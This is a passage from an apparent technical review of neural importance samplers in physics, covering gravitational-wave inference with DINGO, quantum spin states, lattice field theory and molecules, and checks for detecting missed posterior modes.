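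Graph colouring is a rare case where this problem can be avoided. Ciarella and colleagues first pick a random colouring, then build a random graph around it so that the colouring is a typical sample for that graph. This *planting* gives them one correct sample even at temperatures where no known method could find one in reasonable time. Colourings from their reverse-KL networks had higher energy than the planted colouring and at first changed faster under local moves, so they were not typical samples even of the small part of the target they came from. Planting requires a model in which one can choose the answer before the problem, which most scientific data sets do not allow.

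The black-hole benchmark has no such reference, because Sasli and colleagues know which signal they added but not the exact posterior for the number of packets. Their stopping rule therefore compares each chain with itself. A chain that missed the same region in both halves of its run could still meet the rule, and might well meet it sooner than a chain that visited that region.

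## Use in the physical sciences

The correct answer is unknown for real data, so physicists check neural samplers against slower conventional ones or rely on the importance weights. Both checks have worked best in gravitational-wave astronomy, where a signal has about 15 unknown parameters and a computer can evaluate the likelihood for any proposed values. In other fields, the target distribution has thousands of unknowns or takes so long to evaluate that researchers approximate it.

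### Black-hole mergers

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as a faint signal in noise. Astronomers want to infer the masses, spins, distance, sky position and a few other quantities. A waveform model predicts the signal $h(x)$ for any parameters $x$. If the noise is Gaussian with a known spectrum, the log likelihood is, up to a constant,

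$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{|d_k - h_k(x)|^2}{\sigma_k^2},$$

where $d_k$ is the measured data at frequency $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the noise level there. Most of the computing time goes into simulating $h(x)$.

Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, take their proposals from DINGO, a normalizing flow that takes the detector data as input and returns a distribution over the parameters. Like inference compilation, DINGO trains on simulated pairs of parameters and data by minimising forward KL. For each event, they draw 100,000 samples from the flow and weight them using the explicit likelihood.

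They first had to solve two problems. The network estimated one parameter poorly, the phase of the wave at a reference frequency, and often returned the prior for it. The phase is of no physical interest, but the likelihood depends on it sharply. They therefore let the network propose the other 14 parameters and draw the phase from its exact conditional distribution, which they compute on a grid of 5,001 values. Because they reuse the components of each simulated waveform, the whole grid takes little more computation than a single likelihood evaluation.

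The other problem was that the most accurate version of DINGO has no density. It alternates between estimating when the signal reached each detector and estimating the parameters given those times, usually for about 30 rounds. Dax and colleagues train a small second flow on the resulting arrival times, which gives them a joint density for the times and parameters. On GW150914, the first signal detected, this method's ESS was 28.8 percent of the number of draws, a fraction astronomers call the sample efficiency. A simpler network that does not align the arrival times reached 1.5 percent.

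Dax and colleagues checked their results for two events against LALInference, an established MCMC program, and Bilby, run with nested sampling, another conventional method. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each result's single-parameter distributions and LALInference's, in thousandths of a nat. Astronomers treat two results as indistinguishable if the largest divergence is at most 2.

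| Event and method | Average difference | Largest difference | Estimate of log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914, network alone | 2.2 | 7.2 | |
| GW150914, network with weights | 0.5 | 1.4 | −15831.87 ± 0.01 |
| GW150914, Bilby | 1.8 | 4.0 | −15831.78 ± 0.10 |
| GW151012, network alone | 9.0 | 53.4 | |
| GW151012, network with weights | 0.7 | 2.2 | −16412.88 ± 0.01 |
| GW151012, Bilby | 1.1 | 4.1 | −16412.73 ± 0.09 |

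For GW151012, the network's unweighted estimate of a combination of the two masses was clearly wrong, and weighting corrected it. After weighting, DINGO's results were closer to LALInference's than Bilby's were. The comparison was made one parameter at a time, so it could miss errors in how the parameters vary together.

Across 42 mergers, DINGO with importance weights had a median efficiency of 10.9 percent with the faster of two waveform models and 4.4 percent with the slower one. With the slower model, it took about 10 hours per event on 64 processor cores, whereas a conventional sampler would need several months. Conventional samplers often have efficiencies about a hundred times lower. A Markov chain also has to evaluate its likelihoods one after another, while importance sampling can evaluate all of them in parallel.

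Astronomers call $Z$ the evidence. With $n$ draws and efficiency $\epsilon$, the standard error of $\log Z$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{n\,\epsilon}},$$

or 0.008 for GW151012, roughly a tenth of Bilby's. This formula takes $\epsilon$ from the same draws, so it is too small if the proposal misses part of the posterior. DINGO's estimates were in fact lower than Bilby's for both events, by 0.09 and 0.15, and a missed region would cause a difference in this direction. A gap of 0.15 would mean that the proposal had missed about 14 percent of the posterior.

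To find out why DINGO and Bilby gave different evidence estimates for GW151012, Dax and colleagues trained a new flow on about a million Bilby samples and used it as the proposal in place of DINGO's. If Bilby had found a region that DINGO missed, the new flow would have proposed samples there. The new estimate of the log evidence was −16412.89, almost the same as DINGO's, so the difference probably came from Bilby's estimate. The test cannot rule out a region that both samplers missed.

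### Low efficiency as an alarm

A very low efficiency means that the network's answer is inconsistent with the explicit likelihood. Dax and colleagues tested whether low efficiency could reveal failures by using data on which the network should fail. Data with no signal but a short burst of detector noise, known as a glitch, gave an efficiency of about 0.001 percent.

They also built an adversarial example by starting from random noise and adjusting the data over 400 steps until the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914. Judged by the network's output alone, the data would have looked like a normal black-hole merger. After importance weighting, the sampling efficiency was 0.006 percent, compared with 1.48 percent for the same network on the real signal.

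Among the 42 real events, low efficiencies had several possible causes. GW200129 had efficiencies of 0.1 and 0.4 percent with the two waveform models. Its data contain a glitch, and the black holes' orbit may have wobbled more strongly than either model can describe. GW200322, with an efficiency of at most 0.1 percent, may be a random fluctuation in the noise rather than a merger. GW191204_110529 lies near the lower edge of the mass range in the training data, so the network itself was probably the cause, and training on a wider range might help. The efficiency alone does not distinguish these cases, so someone has to examine each event.

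Importance weights cannot correct for bad data, because a glitch makes a likelihood that assumes Gaussian noise wrong. Low sampling efficiency still tends to reveal the problem, because the network was trained on simulated data with the same assumption and usually proposes poor samples when that assumption fails. But an error in the likelihood can also leave the efficiency normal.

Such an error occurred in this work. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* that the earlier study's likelihood used the wrong factor to account for the window that smooths the ends of each stretch of data. They think the mistake probably lowered the efficiencies, but neither the median of around 10 percent nor the close agreement with LALInference had made it apparent.

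Dax and colleagues say that importance sampling "guarantees robust results by marking failure cases with a low sample efficiency". Their supplement describes an exception in which a small sample misses part of the posterior, making the estimated evidence and its error bar both too low. For GW200129, the estimated evidence jumped whenever a draw with a very large weight appeared, and the efficiency kept falling as they drew more samples. They recommend checking whether the estimate stabilizes as the number of draws grows. They found such failures rare, which they attribute to training on forward KL. Most of DINGO's errors made the proposal too broad, which only increases the number of draws needed.

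### Neutron stars and more detectors

Neutron star mergers can also produce light, so astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes. The gravitational-wave signals from these mergers last for minutes, which made the original DINGO unreliable. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that estimates all 17 parameters in about a second. The paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2025 as *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*.

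This version starts from a rough estimate of the *chirp mass*, the combination of the two masses that largely determines how fast the signal's frequency rises. The software uses this estimate to remove most of the signal's oscillations and compress the data by a factor of 60 or more. The network then proposes only chirp masses in a narrow window around the estimate, so the result is exact only if the whole posterior lies inside that window, as it did for the two real neutron-star mergers analysed.

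The efficiencies were 10.8 percent for GW170817, the merger that astronomers also observed with telescopes in 2017, and 51.3 percent for GW190425. On simulated signals analysed before the merger, average efficiencies ranged from 36 to 49 percent. On one graphics processor, drawing 50,000 samples took 0.37 seconds and computing their likelihoods took another 0.19 seconds. When the likelihood is this fast to compute, there is little reason to omit the correction. The estimated sky regions were typically 30 percent smaller than those of Bayestar, the approximate method astronomers use for quick alerts.

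Efficiency falls as the data improve. For the planned Cosmic Explorer detector, Dax and colleagues simulated a signal about a thousand times stronger than the noise, and the efficiency dropped substantially. More informative data make the posterior narrower, which makes it harder for a flow to match. Kofler and colleagues found the same pattern when they added detectors. On simulated black-hole mergers, their median efficiency was 26.9 percent with one detector, 6.8 percent with two and 3.3 percent with three.

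The main advance of DINGO-T1, a transformer developed by Kofler and colleagues, is that it accepts any subset of the data. Earlier networks worked only for a fixed set of detectors and a fixed frequency range. The team randomly removed parts of the input during training to make this possible. They estimate that their analyses would otherwise have required 94 separate networks. DINGO-T1's median efficiency was 4.2 percent on 48 real events, compared with 1.4 percent for a standard DINGO network on the 30 events with three detectors. With two detectors, DINGO-T1 reached 11 percent, about the same as the older version with arrival-time alignment.

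Training took 9.5 days on eight graphics processors. For each event, sampling from the network then takes less than five seconds, and drawing the phase and computing the weights take another five to ten minutes on 64 processor cores. Low efficiency also limits which scientific questions researchers can answer with the method. Kofler and colleagues tested general relativity by comparing the early and late parts of each signal, but only seven events had high enough efficiency to yield 5,000 posterior samples. All seven were consistent with the theory.

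Astronomers now use DINGO with weights as an ordinary research tool. *Evidence for eccentricity in the population of binary black holes* (2024) uses it to look for mergers with elongated orbits, and *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) applies it to signals bent by a massive object on their way to Earth. *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025) uses it to evaluate designs for future detectors and compares the results with Bilby's.

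### Quantum states

A quantum system of $N$ spins, each pointing up or down, has a *wave function* $\psi$ that assigns a complex number to each of the $2^N$ configurations $s$. The probability of observing $s$ is proportional to $|\psi(s)|^2$. There are far too many values to store, so physicists train a network to compute $\psi(s)$ by adjusting it until the energy is as low as possible. Each adjustment requires samples from $|\psi|^2$.

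*Neural importance resampling* (Ledinauskas and Anisimovas, 2026) samples from a distribution given by one neural network, using a second network, an autoregressive transformer, to propose configurations. The method weights the proposals and resamples them in proportion to the weights. This correction makes the samples follow the first network's distribution, whether or not that distribution resembles the system's true lowest-energy state.

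The target also changes with every update, so the proposal network trains on the resampled configurations after each round of sampling. If the efficiency is below a threshold (10 percent in their main experiments), the wave function stays unchanged while the sampler draws new configurations and trains the proposal again. They repeated the whole calculation for a frustrated magnet on a $10 \times 10$ grid with proposal networks of different sizes.

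| Parameters of the proposal network | ESS as a fraction | Final energy per spin |
|---|---|---|
| 7,938 | 0.01 | abandoned |
| 11,154 | 0.03 | abandoned |
| 14,370 | 0.10 | −0.4969 |
| 30,210 | 0.15 | −0.4966 |
| 42,786 | 0.21 | −0.4968 |
| 55,362 | 0.28 | −0.4969 |

This tests the claim directly. The proposal with an efficiency of 0.10 needed almost three times as many draws as the best one and reached the same energy. But the two worst proposals made the calculation so slow that Ledinauskas and Anisimovas abandoned those runs without a result. The best published energies are slightly lower, at about −0.4976. Since all the completed runs ended at nearly the same value, the gap probably comes from the wave-function network or its training.

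Ledinauskas and Anisimovas also compared their sampler with a Markov chain that makes local moves. They used a magnet whose two most probable configurations are all spins up and all spins down. On an $8 \times 8$ grid, training with the chain was often unstable and settled on an energy that was too high, while training with learned proposals remained stable. They confirmed that the chain's inaccurate sampling was the cause by using a $3 \times 2$ grid, where they could compute every probability exactly. As training progressed, the learned sampler got closer to the exact distribution and the chain got further away. They did not compare with tempering or with moves that flip all the spins at once, either of which might have helped the chain.

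They describe their sampling as unbiased, but resampling from a finite batch is only approximately correct. When they trained the proposal on reverse KL, it often missed whole groups of probable configurations, so they switched to forward KL. They also set a minimum probability for each spin value. This satisfies the support condition but guarantees little in practice, because with a minimum of 0.001 the proposal could still give a configuration of 100 spins a probability as low as $10^{-300}$.

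### Lattice field theory

In lattice field theory, physicists compute the behaviour of particles from fields on a grid of points. These problems have many more unknowns than those in gravitational-wave astronomy, which greatly affects efficiency. If the log weights are roughly Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the efficiency is $e^{-s^2}$. DINGO's median efficiency of 10.9 percent corresponds to a variance of 2.2, or about 0.15 for each of the 15 parameters. With the same variance per unknown, a problem with 100 unknowns would have an efficiency of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The best quantum-state proposal had an efficiency of 28 percent on 100 spins because its variance per spin was more than ten times smaller.

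Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan introduced flow proposals with a Metropolis correction to lattice field theory in 2019, in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*. They worked with a simple field on grids of up to $14 \times 14$ points. They aimed to avoid *critical slowing down*, the steep rise in the time between a conventional chain's independent samples near a phase transition.

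Extending this to larger grids is difficult. If distant parts of the field are nearly independent, the weight of a large configuration is roughly the product of the weights of its blocks. For $m$ blocks that each have efficiency $\epsilon$, the total efficiency is then $\epsilon^m$. A flow with 50 percent efficiency on a $14 \times 14$ grid would have about 6 percent on a $28 \times 28$ grid and 0.0015 percent on a $56 \times 56$ grid. Realistic theories have four dimensions, where doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of blocks by 16.

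More training can maintain the acceptance rate as the grid grows, but only up to a point. In 2021, Del Debbio, Marsh Rossney and Wilson found that the training needed to maintain a given acceptance rate grew steeply with grid size. In *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD* (2022), Abbott and colleagues argue that no single scaling law applies, because each combination of architecture and training method behaves differently, and conclude that researchers have to test scalability by experiment.

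Evaluating the target is another obstacle. Białas and colleagues tested their faster training method on a two-dimensional model whose target contains the determinant of a matrix with $2L^2$ rows on an $L \times L$ grid. The method beat the standard one at $L = 12$, and its advantage grew quickly up to $L = 24$, where the matrix has 1,152 rows. In quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons, the corresponding matrix has 12 rows per grid point. A grid of $64^3 \times 128$ points would give about 400 million rows, far too many to compute the determinant directly.

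Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly stayed with simpler models, such as the XY model of magnetism on grids of up to $96 \times 96$ arrows. At that size, an efficiency of 10.9 percent allows a variance of only 0.00024 per arrow. In QCD itself, Abbott and colleagues used a flow in a 2024 study to transform existing configurations from one setting of the theory to a nearby one, so the flow only has to learn the difference between two similar distributions. Conventional chains still supply the starting configurations.

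### Molecules and particle collisions

Conventional simulations of a molecule follow its motion in tiny time steps and can stay near one shape for a very long time. *Boltzmann generators*, which Noé, Olsson and colleagues introduced in 2019, use a normalizing flow to propose whole shapes and weight each one using the known energy. One example was a protein with 892 atoms.

Energies rise steeply when two atoms come too close together, so small errors in the proposed positions can produce very uneven weights. If each atom adds 0.05 to the variance of the log weight, the efficiency is 33 percent for a molecule of 22 atoms but about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ for one of 892 atoms. A flow therefore needs a far smaller error per atom for a protein than for a small molecule. Even for the 22-atom molecule that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the correction fixed the energies but distorted the proportions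 of the different shapes.

Tan and colleagues tried two remedies in 2025. Their *sequential Boltzmann generators* replace the single large correction with a series of small ones, as in SMC, and extend the approach to short chains of about six amino acids. In a separate paper, they trained one large flow on simulations of many chains of up to eight amino acids, so that it can propose shapes for chains outside its training data. Such a flow could save more time than one trained for a single molecule, because the user does not have to simulate the molecule of interest first.

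Particle physics provides the largest example of inference compilation. In 2019, Baydin and colleagues applied it to Sherpa, a C++ program of about a million lines that simulates particle collisions, to infer how a short-lived particle, the tau lepton, had decayed. They left the simulator in C++ and intercepted its requests for random numbers so that a network could supply the values. A run can involve any of tens of thousands of distinct random choices. The resulting posterior agreed well with that of a Markov chain that had run for days.

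### When physicists relax the correction

When astronomers need an alert within seconds, speed can matter more than exactness, so Dax and colleagues suggest using DINGO's black-hole results without weights. The unweighted results were already accurate for most events, but the error for GW151012 was large, and the weights were needed to identify which results were unreliable.

One can also keep the importance weights but approximate the target. Dax and colleagues get neutron-star results in a second by averaging the data over neighbouring frequencies before they compute the likelihood. When they repeated the calculation for GW170817 with the full likelihood, it took 13 seconds and gave practically identical results. Munk and colleagues went further in their work on aircraft parts, replacing the simulator with a network that ran up to 27 times faster. The temperature they infer helps decide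 whether a part is safe, so an error in the approximate target could have serious consequences.

When a few draws have enormous weights, a third compromise, mentioned by Dax and colleagues (2022), is to normalise the weights within small batches. No draw can then count for more than its whole batch of $k$ draws. This smooths the results but adds a bias that more batches do not remove. The bias is small only if the undersampled regions hold little probability or are scattered evenly.

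A fast approximation can serve as the proposal for an exact calculation. To compare theories of neutron-star matter, Dax and colleagues (2024) need the evidence for each theory, which is an integral over the two masses. One network estimates the integrand 100,000 times per second with no guarantee of accuracy. A second network with importance weights is accurate but a hundred times slower. They use the first network to choose the masses and the second to evaluate the integrand at those masses. The integral then takes one to three seconds, with an efficiency of about 50 percent.

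All of this depends on an explicit likelihood, which assumes Gaussian noise, and real detector noise is not exactly Gaussian. A network could train on recorded noise, including glitches, and learn its properties without a formula. Dax and colleagues see this as the next step for gravitational-wave astronomy. Such a network might describe the real detectors better than the Gaussian model, but there would be no $\gamma$ with which to compute the weights.

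## Missed regions and the checks meant to catch them

Dax and colleagues treat low sampling efficiency as a sign that a network's proposals do not fit the target. But efficiency stays high when a network omits a whole region and fits the rest well. In the magnet benchmark of He and colleagues, two samplers missed half the target yet had an ESS of about 98 percent. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, a September preprint by Xu (2026), examines how such failures arise and proposes a check that takes little compute.

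### Nearly perfect ESS with most of the target missing

Xu's first target is a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions. One of the Gaussians holds 12.9 percent of the probability. A sampler that drew only from this Gaussian missed the other 87.1 percent, but its effective sample size (ESS) was still between 97.9 and 99.6 percent of the number of draws.

The ESS is high because the target density is 0.129 times the proposal density at every point the sampler draws, so all the weights are nearly equal. It remains high despite small errors within $S$, the part of the target that the sampler covers. Suppose the log density of the proposal differs from that of the target restricted to $S$ by at most $\delta$. Xu proves that the ESS fraction is then at least $e^{-4\delta}$. For $\delta = 0.05$ this bound is 0.82, whether $S$ holds 99 percent of the target or 1 percent.

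Trained networks failed in the same way as the sampler Xu designed to fail. Normalizing flows trained on reverse KL covered two of the eight Gaussians and missed between 78 and 87 percent of the target, yet their ESS fractions were 0.907, 0.927 and 0.965. The reverse KL divergence of such a flow is between 1.5 and 2, which is not small, but the user cannot see this because the training loss equals the divergence minus the unknown $\log Z$.

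### Lost support and misallocated weight

Divide the target into regions around its peaks. Let $\pi_j$ be the target's share of region $j$ and $q_j$ the sampler's. Xu defines the missing mass as

$$M = \sum_j \max(0,\; \pi_j - q_j)$$

and splits it into two parts. *Lost support* comes from regions that the sampler never enters, and *misallocated weight* from regions that it enters too rarely. As an example, take three regions with target shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that the sampler fits the target's shape perfectly inside every region it enters.

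| Sampler's shares | Lost support | Misallocated weight | ESS fraction | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | $0.8\,Z$ |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.84 | $0.8\,Z$ |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.62 | $Z$ |

The ESS drops only when the proportions among the visited regions are wrong, and the average weight drops only when a region is missing. The second fact holds in general, because

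$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\gamma}{q}\right] = \int_S \gamma(x)\,dx = Z\,(1 - \text{lost support}).$$

A reliable second estimate of $Z$, such as one from SMC, can therefore be compared with the first to measure lost support. The comparison does not detect misallocated weight, no matter how much computing is used. Xu built twelve samplers that reached every region but in various proportions, with up to 64 percent of the mass misallocated, and the SMC comparison showed nothing missing for any of them. The ESS did fall, but sometimes only slightly, and was still 0.84 with 18 percent misallocated.

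In a sampler that uses importance weights, lost support is a more serious failure than wrong proportions, because the weights can correct proportions only among regions that the draws have reached.

Whether a region counts as dropped also depends on the number of draws. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, treat a region as dropped if $q < \epsilon\pi$ throughout it, for some small $\epsilon$. If the region holds a share $m$ of the target, the probability that all $N$ draws miss it is at least about $1 - \epsilon N m$. A network with positive density everywhere can therefore still miss a region at any realistic $N$.

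Both failures can come from the same network design. Xu trained a diffusion sampler on a target with 32 peaks. With one setting for limiting large gradients, the sampler reached a single peak and lost 57 percent of the target. With another, it reached all 32 peaks but misallocated 56 percent. Weights on whole paths give both an ESS and an estimate of $Z$ for such samplers, so Xu goes too far in stating that no existing diagnostic applies to them because they provide no density for their final samples. *Beyond ELBOs* defines these path-based measures and includes the type of sampler Xu's design builds on.

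### Searching for missing peaks

Xu argues that detecting a missing region should take less computing than sampling it correctly, because one point inside the region and the local curvature are enough to estimate how much probability it holds. The check has three steps:

1. *Mode search.* An optimiser starts from many scattered points and climbs $\log\gamma$ until it reaches a peak. The last steps use second derivatives, because simpler methods often stopped short of the peak or at saddle points.
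2. *Local mass.* Each peak $x_j$ in $d$ dimensions gets the mass of a Gaussian with the same height and curvature,
$$m_j = \gamma(x_j)\,\frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det A_j}}, \qquad A_j = -\nabla^2 \log\gamma(x_j),$$
and dividing by the total gives an estimate of $\pi_j$.
3. *Coverage.* The user draws samples from the network and assigns each one to the nearest peak, measuring distance relative to the peak's width. The resulting fractions estimate $q_j$.

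For example, if two peaks in one dimension are equally high and the second is three times as wide, their estimated shares of the total mass are 0.25 and 0.75. If a sampler puts 90 percent of its draws near the first peak and 10 percent near the second, its estimated missing mass is $0.75 - 0.10 = 0.65$. The check requires neither $Z$ nor the network's density. Real peaks are not exactly Gaussian, but an error factor common to all of them cancels when the masses are converted to shares.

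Xu tested the check on three 16-dimensional targets whose shares can be computed exactly: the eight Gaussians and two targets with 32 non-Gaussian peaks. With 256 starting points, the check used the equivalent of 2.7 percent of the network's training budget, and its average error in $M$ was 0.018 on the Gaussians and about 0.001 on the other two. The SMC comparison used the equivalent of 70 to 280 percent of the training budget, and its errors were 0.015 on the Gaussians and 0.008 and 0.11 on the other two.

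Because the search can miss peaks, Xu adds a self-test that compares the full search with one that has a quarter as many starting points. A result fails if the number of peaks or their total mass grows by 10 percent or more from the smaller search to the full one, or if peaks found only once contain at least 5 percent of the mass. Xu ran 60 configurations (three targets, four search sizes and five random seeds). Sixteen passed the self-test, and in 15 of those the estimate of $M$ was accurate to within 0.01.

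The low compute figure and the good record mostly come from different search sizes. Thirteen of the 16 passes used 1,024 starting points, which raised the compute to about 10 percent of that used for training on the Gaussian mixture, still a modest amount. At the 2.7 percent setting, only two of 15 configurations passed, so a user would usually have received a fairly accurate estimate along with a warning not to trust it. The thresholds are heuristic, and Xu did not calibrate them on a separate set of targets.

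Parallel tempering can also reveal missing mass, because its samples give each region's share directly. On one of the 32-peak targets, it matched the true $M$ to four decimal places but used almost 16 times as much computation as the check.

The check takes longer as the number of variables grows. In 128 dimensions it took 19 percent as long as training, and Xu extrapolates that the two would take equally long at about 700. The check also requires continuous variables, so it doesn't work for samplers of spins or graph colourings.

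The check did not work at any useful temperature on a cluster of 13 atoms with roughly 1,500 locally stable shapes. At low temperatures, nearly all the probability belongs to one shape, so a sampler has no other important shape to miss. At temperatures high enough for several shapes to matter, a search from 500 starting points found only 3 to 4 percent of the weight found by a search from 6,000. Xu therefore has no example of the check catching a collapsed sampler on a realistic energy landscape.

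### Why no finite search can certify coverage

The search and the network can miss the same peak. If one starting point in a thousand leads to a given peak, 1,024 starting points all miss it with probability 0.36. The peak then affects neither the estimate nor the self-test. In one of Xu's runs, the full search and the smaller one found the same four of eight peaks, so the comparison showed no growth, and the estimate was wrong by 0.29. In the worst case, the search finds only the peaks that the network already covers in the right proportions, so the estimated missing mass is zero.

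Xu also proves that no check of this kind can certify a sampler. For any algorithm that estimates $M$ from finitely many finite-precision evaluations of $\gamma$ and its first two derivatives, there are two targets that the algorithm cannot distinguish, even though the sampler misses almost none of one and almost all of the other.

The proof takes the first target and adds a Gaussian bump far from every point that the algorithm evaluated. The bump can hold nearly all the probability of the new target, yet its density falls so quickly with distance that it changes none of the computed values by more than the rounding error. The algorithm therefore follows the same steps and returns the same answer. High-dimensional space has plenty of room for such a bump. With 16 variables, a precision of $10^{-16}$ and a million evaluations, Xu's formula implies that a ball with a radius of only about 25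 times the bump's standard deviation has room for a bump holding 99 percent of the probability.

The result assumes that the bump could be anywhere. Someone who knows that the target lies in a bounded space and has no peaks narrower than a certain width could in principle cover the space with a fine grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Knowledge of the problem, such as a symmetry that relates one peak to another, can also establish facts about the target that an algorithm with access only to $\gamma$ cannot.

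### Checks that use true samples

In their paper on the XY model of magnetism, Białas and colleagues claim that the quality of training affects only the statistical error. They also warn that reweighting can only redistribute probability among configurations that the network has generated. In general, they say, users can discover mode collapse only by comparing the network's results with those of a different method. They consider the danger greatest for systems such as spin glasses, where physicists do not know the structure of the modes well. The claim is compatible with the warning about real runs because it concerns the limit of infinitely many draws.

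Their own comparison uses the *mode-dropping estimator* of Nicoli and colleagues, which combines two estimates of $Z$. The first, $\hat Z_q$, is the average weight of the network's draws. The second, $\hat Z_\pi$, uses samples from the target and the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{\gamma(x)}\right] = \int \frac{\gamma(x)}{Z}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{\gamma(x)}\,dx = \frac{1}{Z} .$$

The estimator is the ratio $W = \hat Z_q/\hat Z_\pi$ of two estimates of the target's normalizing constant $Z$, the first computed from the network's draws and the second from true samples of the target. If the network's draws all miss a region that holds a fraction $m$ of the target's probability, $\hat Z_q$ is about $(1-m)Z$. $\hat Z_\pi$ stays near $Z$, because the true samples include the missed region in the right proportion. $W$ is then about $1-m$, and the resulting error in the probability of any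 event is at most $1-W$.

For the XY model, Białas and colleagues drew true samples with the Wolff algorithm, a conventional method that changes whole clusters of arrows at once. Close to the model's phase transition, they compared a million nearly independent Wolff configurations with a million from the network.

| Grid | ESS as a fraction | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| $16 \times 16$ | 0.976 | 0.99997 ± 0.0002 |
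| $32 \times 32$ | 0.834 | 1.0003 ± 0.0006 |
| $64 \times 64$ | 0.160 | 0.9996 ± 0.002 |
| $96 \times 96$ | 0.074 | 0.998 ± 0.006 |

These networks have the opposite problem to Xu's flows. Their ESS falls steeply as the grid grows, but they miss no substantial part of the target, so the weights can correct their errors. On the largest grid, the energy, the magnetization and a measure of stiffness also agreed with the Wolff results at three temperatures. The error bar on that grid is too wide to rule out a missing region with about 1 percent of the probability.

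They also improved the ESS on the largest grid without retraining, by applying a random symmetry of the grid to each configuration and averaging the network's density over all the symmetries. Four rotations raised the ESS from 0.07 to 0.38 and added 20 percent to the computing time. Sixty-four combined shifts and rotations raised it to 0.81 but took four times the original computing time. This averaging would also restore a missed region that is a mirror image of a covered one, if someone knows the symmetry.

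The mode-dropping estimator can detect a missed region only if its true samples cover that region. If the reference sampler misses the same region as the network, both estimates of $Z$ are too low by the same factor and $W$ equals 1. The Wolff algorithm works very well on the XY model, but Białas and colleagues note that many systems, including spin glasses, frustrated magnets and gauge theories, have no such algorithm. A neural sampler would be most useful for those systems, but this check is also hardest to carry out on them.

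Nicoli and colleagues developed the estimator for a field theory whose energy does not change when every field value changes sign. Past a phase transition, the typical fields are either mostly positive or mostly negative, with equal probability. On a $16 \times 8$ grid, a flow trained on reverse KL produced only one of these two kinds of field, and $W$ was about 0.5. Building the sign symmetry into the flow fixed this. But on a $64 \times 8$ grid, reverse-KL flows fitted the target badly even with the symmetry built in, and $W$ fell towards zero. Flows trained on forward KL kept $W$ close to 1 on both grids, but the larger grid required more than 50 million samples from a conventional chain.

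With 50 million true samples, most averages can be computed without a network. The free energy is an exception because it depends on $Z$, which the samples from one chain do not provide directly. The usual method runs a series of chains at different settings of the theory and adds up the free-energy differences between them. With a flow, one chain at the setting of interest is enough, and the same samples can be used for training and for the check.

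A few true samples can reveal a large gap. If a region holds 10 percent of the target's probability, at least one of 22 independent true samples will fall in it with probability 0.90, however rarely the network proposes it. If the network almost never does, the weight $\gamma/q$ there will be very large. *Beyond ELBOs* recommends such "forward" measures, which average over the target instead of the network's draws. But even in that benchmark, true samples exist for only five of the 12 targets.

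### What the usual diagnostics detect

Most users have no true samples and rely on diagnostics that come with their software. One of these comes from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which fits a power-law tail to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values from the fitted curve. The fit also yields a number $\hat k$, which is larger for heavier tails. Values below 0.5 correspond to finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the smoothed estimates are still usable in practice, and above 0.7 they are unreliable.

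The fitted tail reveals a region that the network rarely proposes, as long as a few draws reach it. *Importance weights distribution in neural samplers* (Białas, 2024), a set of talk slides, reports that the weights for several physics models appear to follow a power law, and that the heaviest tails seem to accompany partial mode collapse. If no draw reaches the region, the fitted tail does not reveal it. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) gives the example of two well-separated Gaussians with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the approximation fits only one of them, every draw has the same weight, so $\hat k$ is zero.

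The same paper argues that in practice a missing peak usually comes with other visible errors. In its example, a model that classifies cancer samples from 7,129 measurements, a Gaussian approximation missed a peak in one parameter and $\hat k$ was 9.8. This is reassuring about crude approximations, but Xu's flows fitted the regions they covered so well that there were few other errors.

Another common diagnostic runs several Markov chains from different starting points and compares them. The statistic $\hat R$ is roughly the total spread of all the chains divided by the typical spread within one. For two chains that each have a standard deviation of 1 around centres 8 apart, it is about 5.7. If both chains explore the same region, it is close to 1, even when the target has other regions that neither chain has visited. A large $\hat R$ has several possible explanations, so *The MCMC convergence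 graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) computes it for every pair of chains and links those that agree, so that chains in the same region form a group.

More chains find more regions, but covering every region can take many chains. With four regions and eight chains that each settle in one at random, at least one region receives no chain in 38 percent of runs. In the same example, the formula of Gu, Lakatos and Hamis gives an average of about one chain that is alone in its region, and in the graph such a chain looks the same as one that has mixed badly. Even when the chains find every region, they do not show how much probability each region holds if they never move between regions.

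With neural proposals, the chains' starting points have to come from the prior or another broad distribution. If the network supplies them, every chain starts in a region that the network covers, and all the chains agree even if the network misses other regions.

*Simulation-based calibration* uses simulated data, so it doesn't need true samples from the real posterior. The user draws a value $x_0$ from the prior, simulates a data set from it, runs the sampler on that data set, and records the fraction of samples above $x_0$. Since $x_0$ is an exact posterior sample for the simulated data, these fractions should be evenly spread between 0 and 1 over many repetitions.

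Suppose the data reveal a number's size but not its sign. The test easily catches a network that samples only positive values, because in half the simulations $x_0$ is negative and lies below every sample. To detect bias in the centre of an approximate posterior, *Yes, but Did It Work?* proposes a milder version of the test, which checks only whether the fractions are symmetric around one half. A network that picked one sign at random for each data set would pass this version, although it always misses half the posterior, but it would fail the full test because too many fractions would be exactly 0 or 1.

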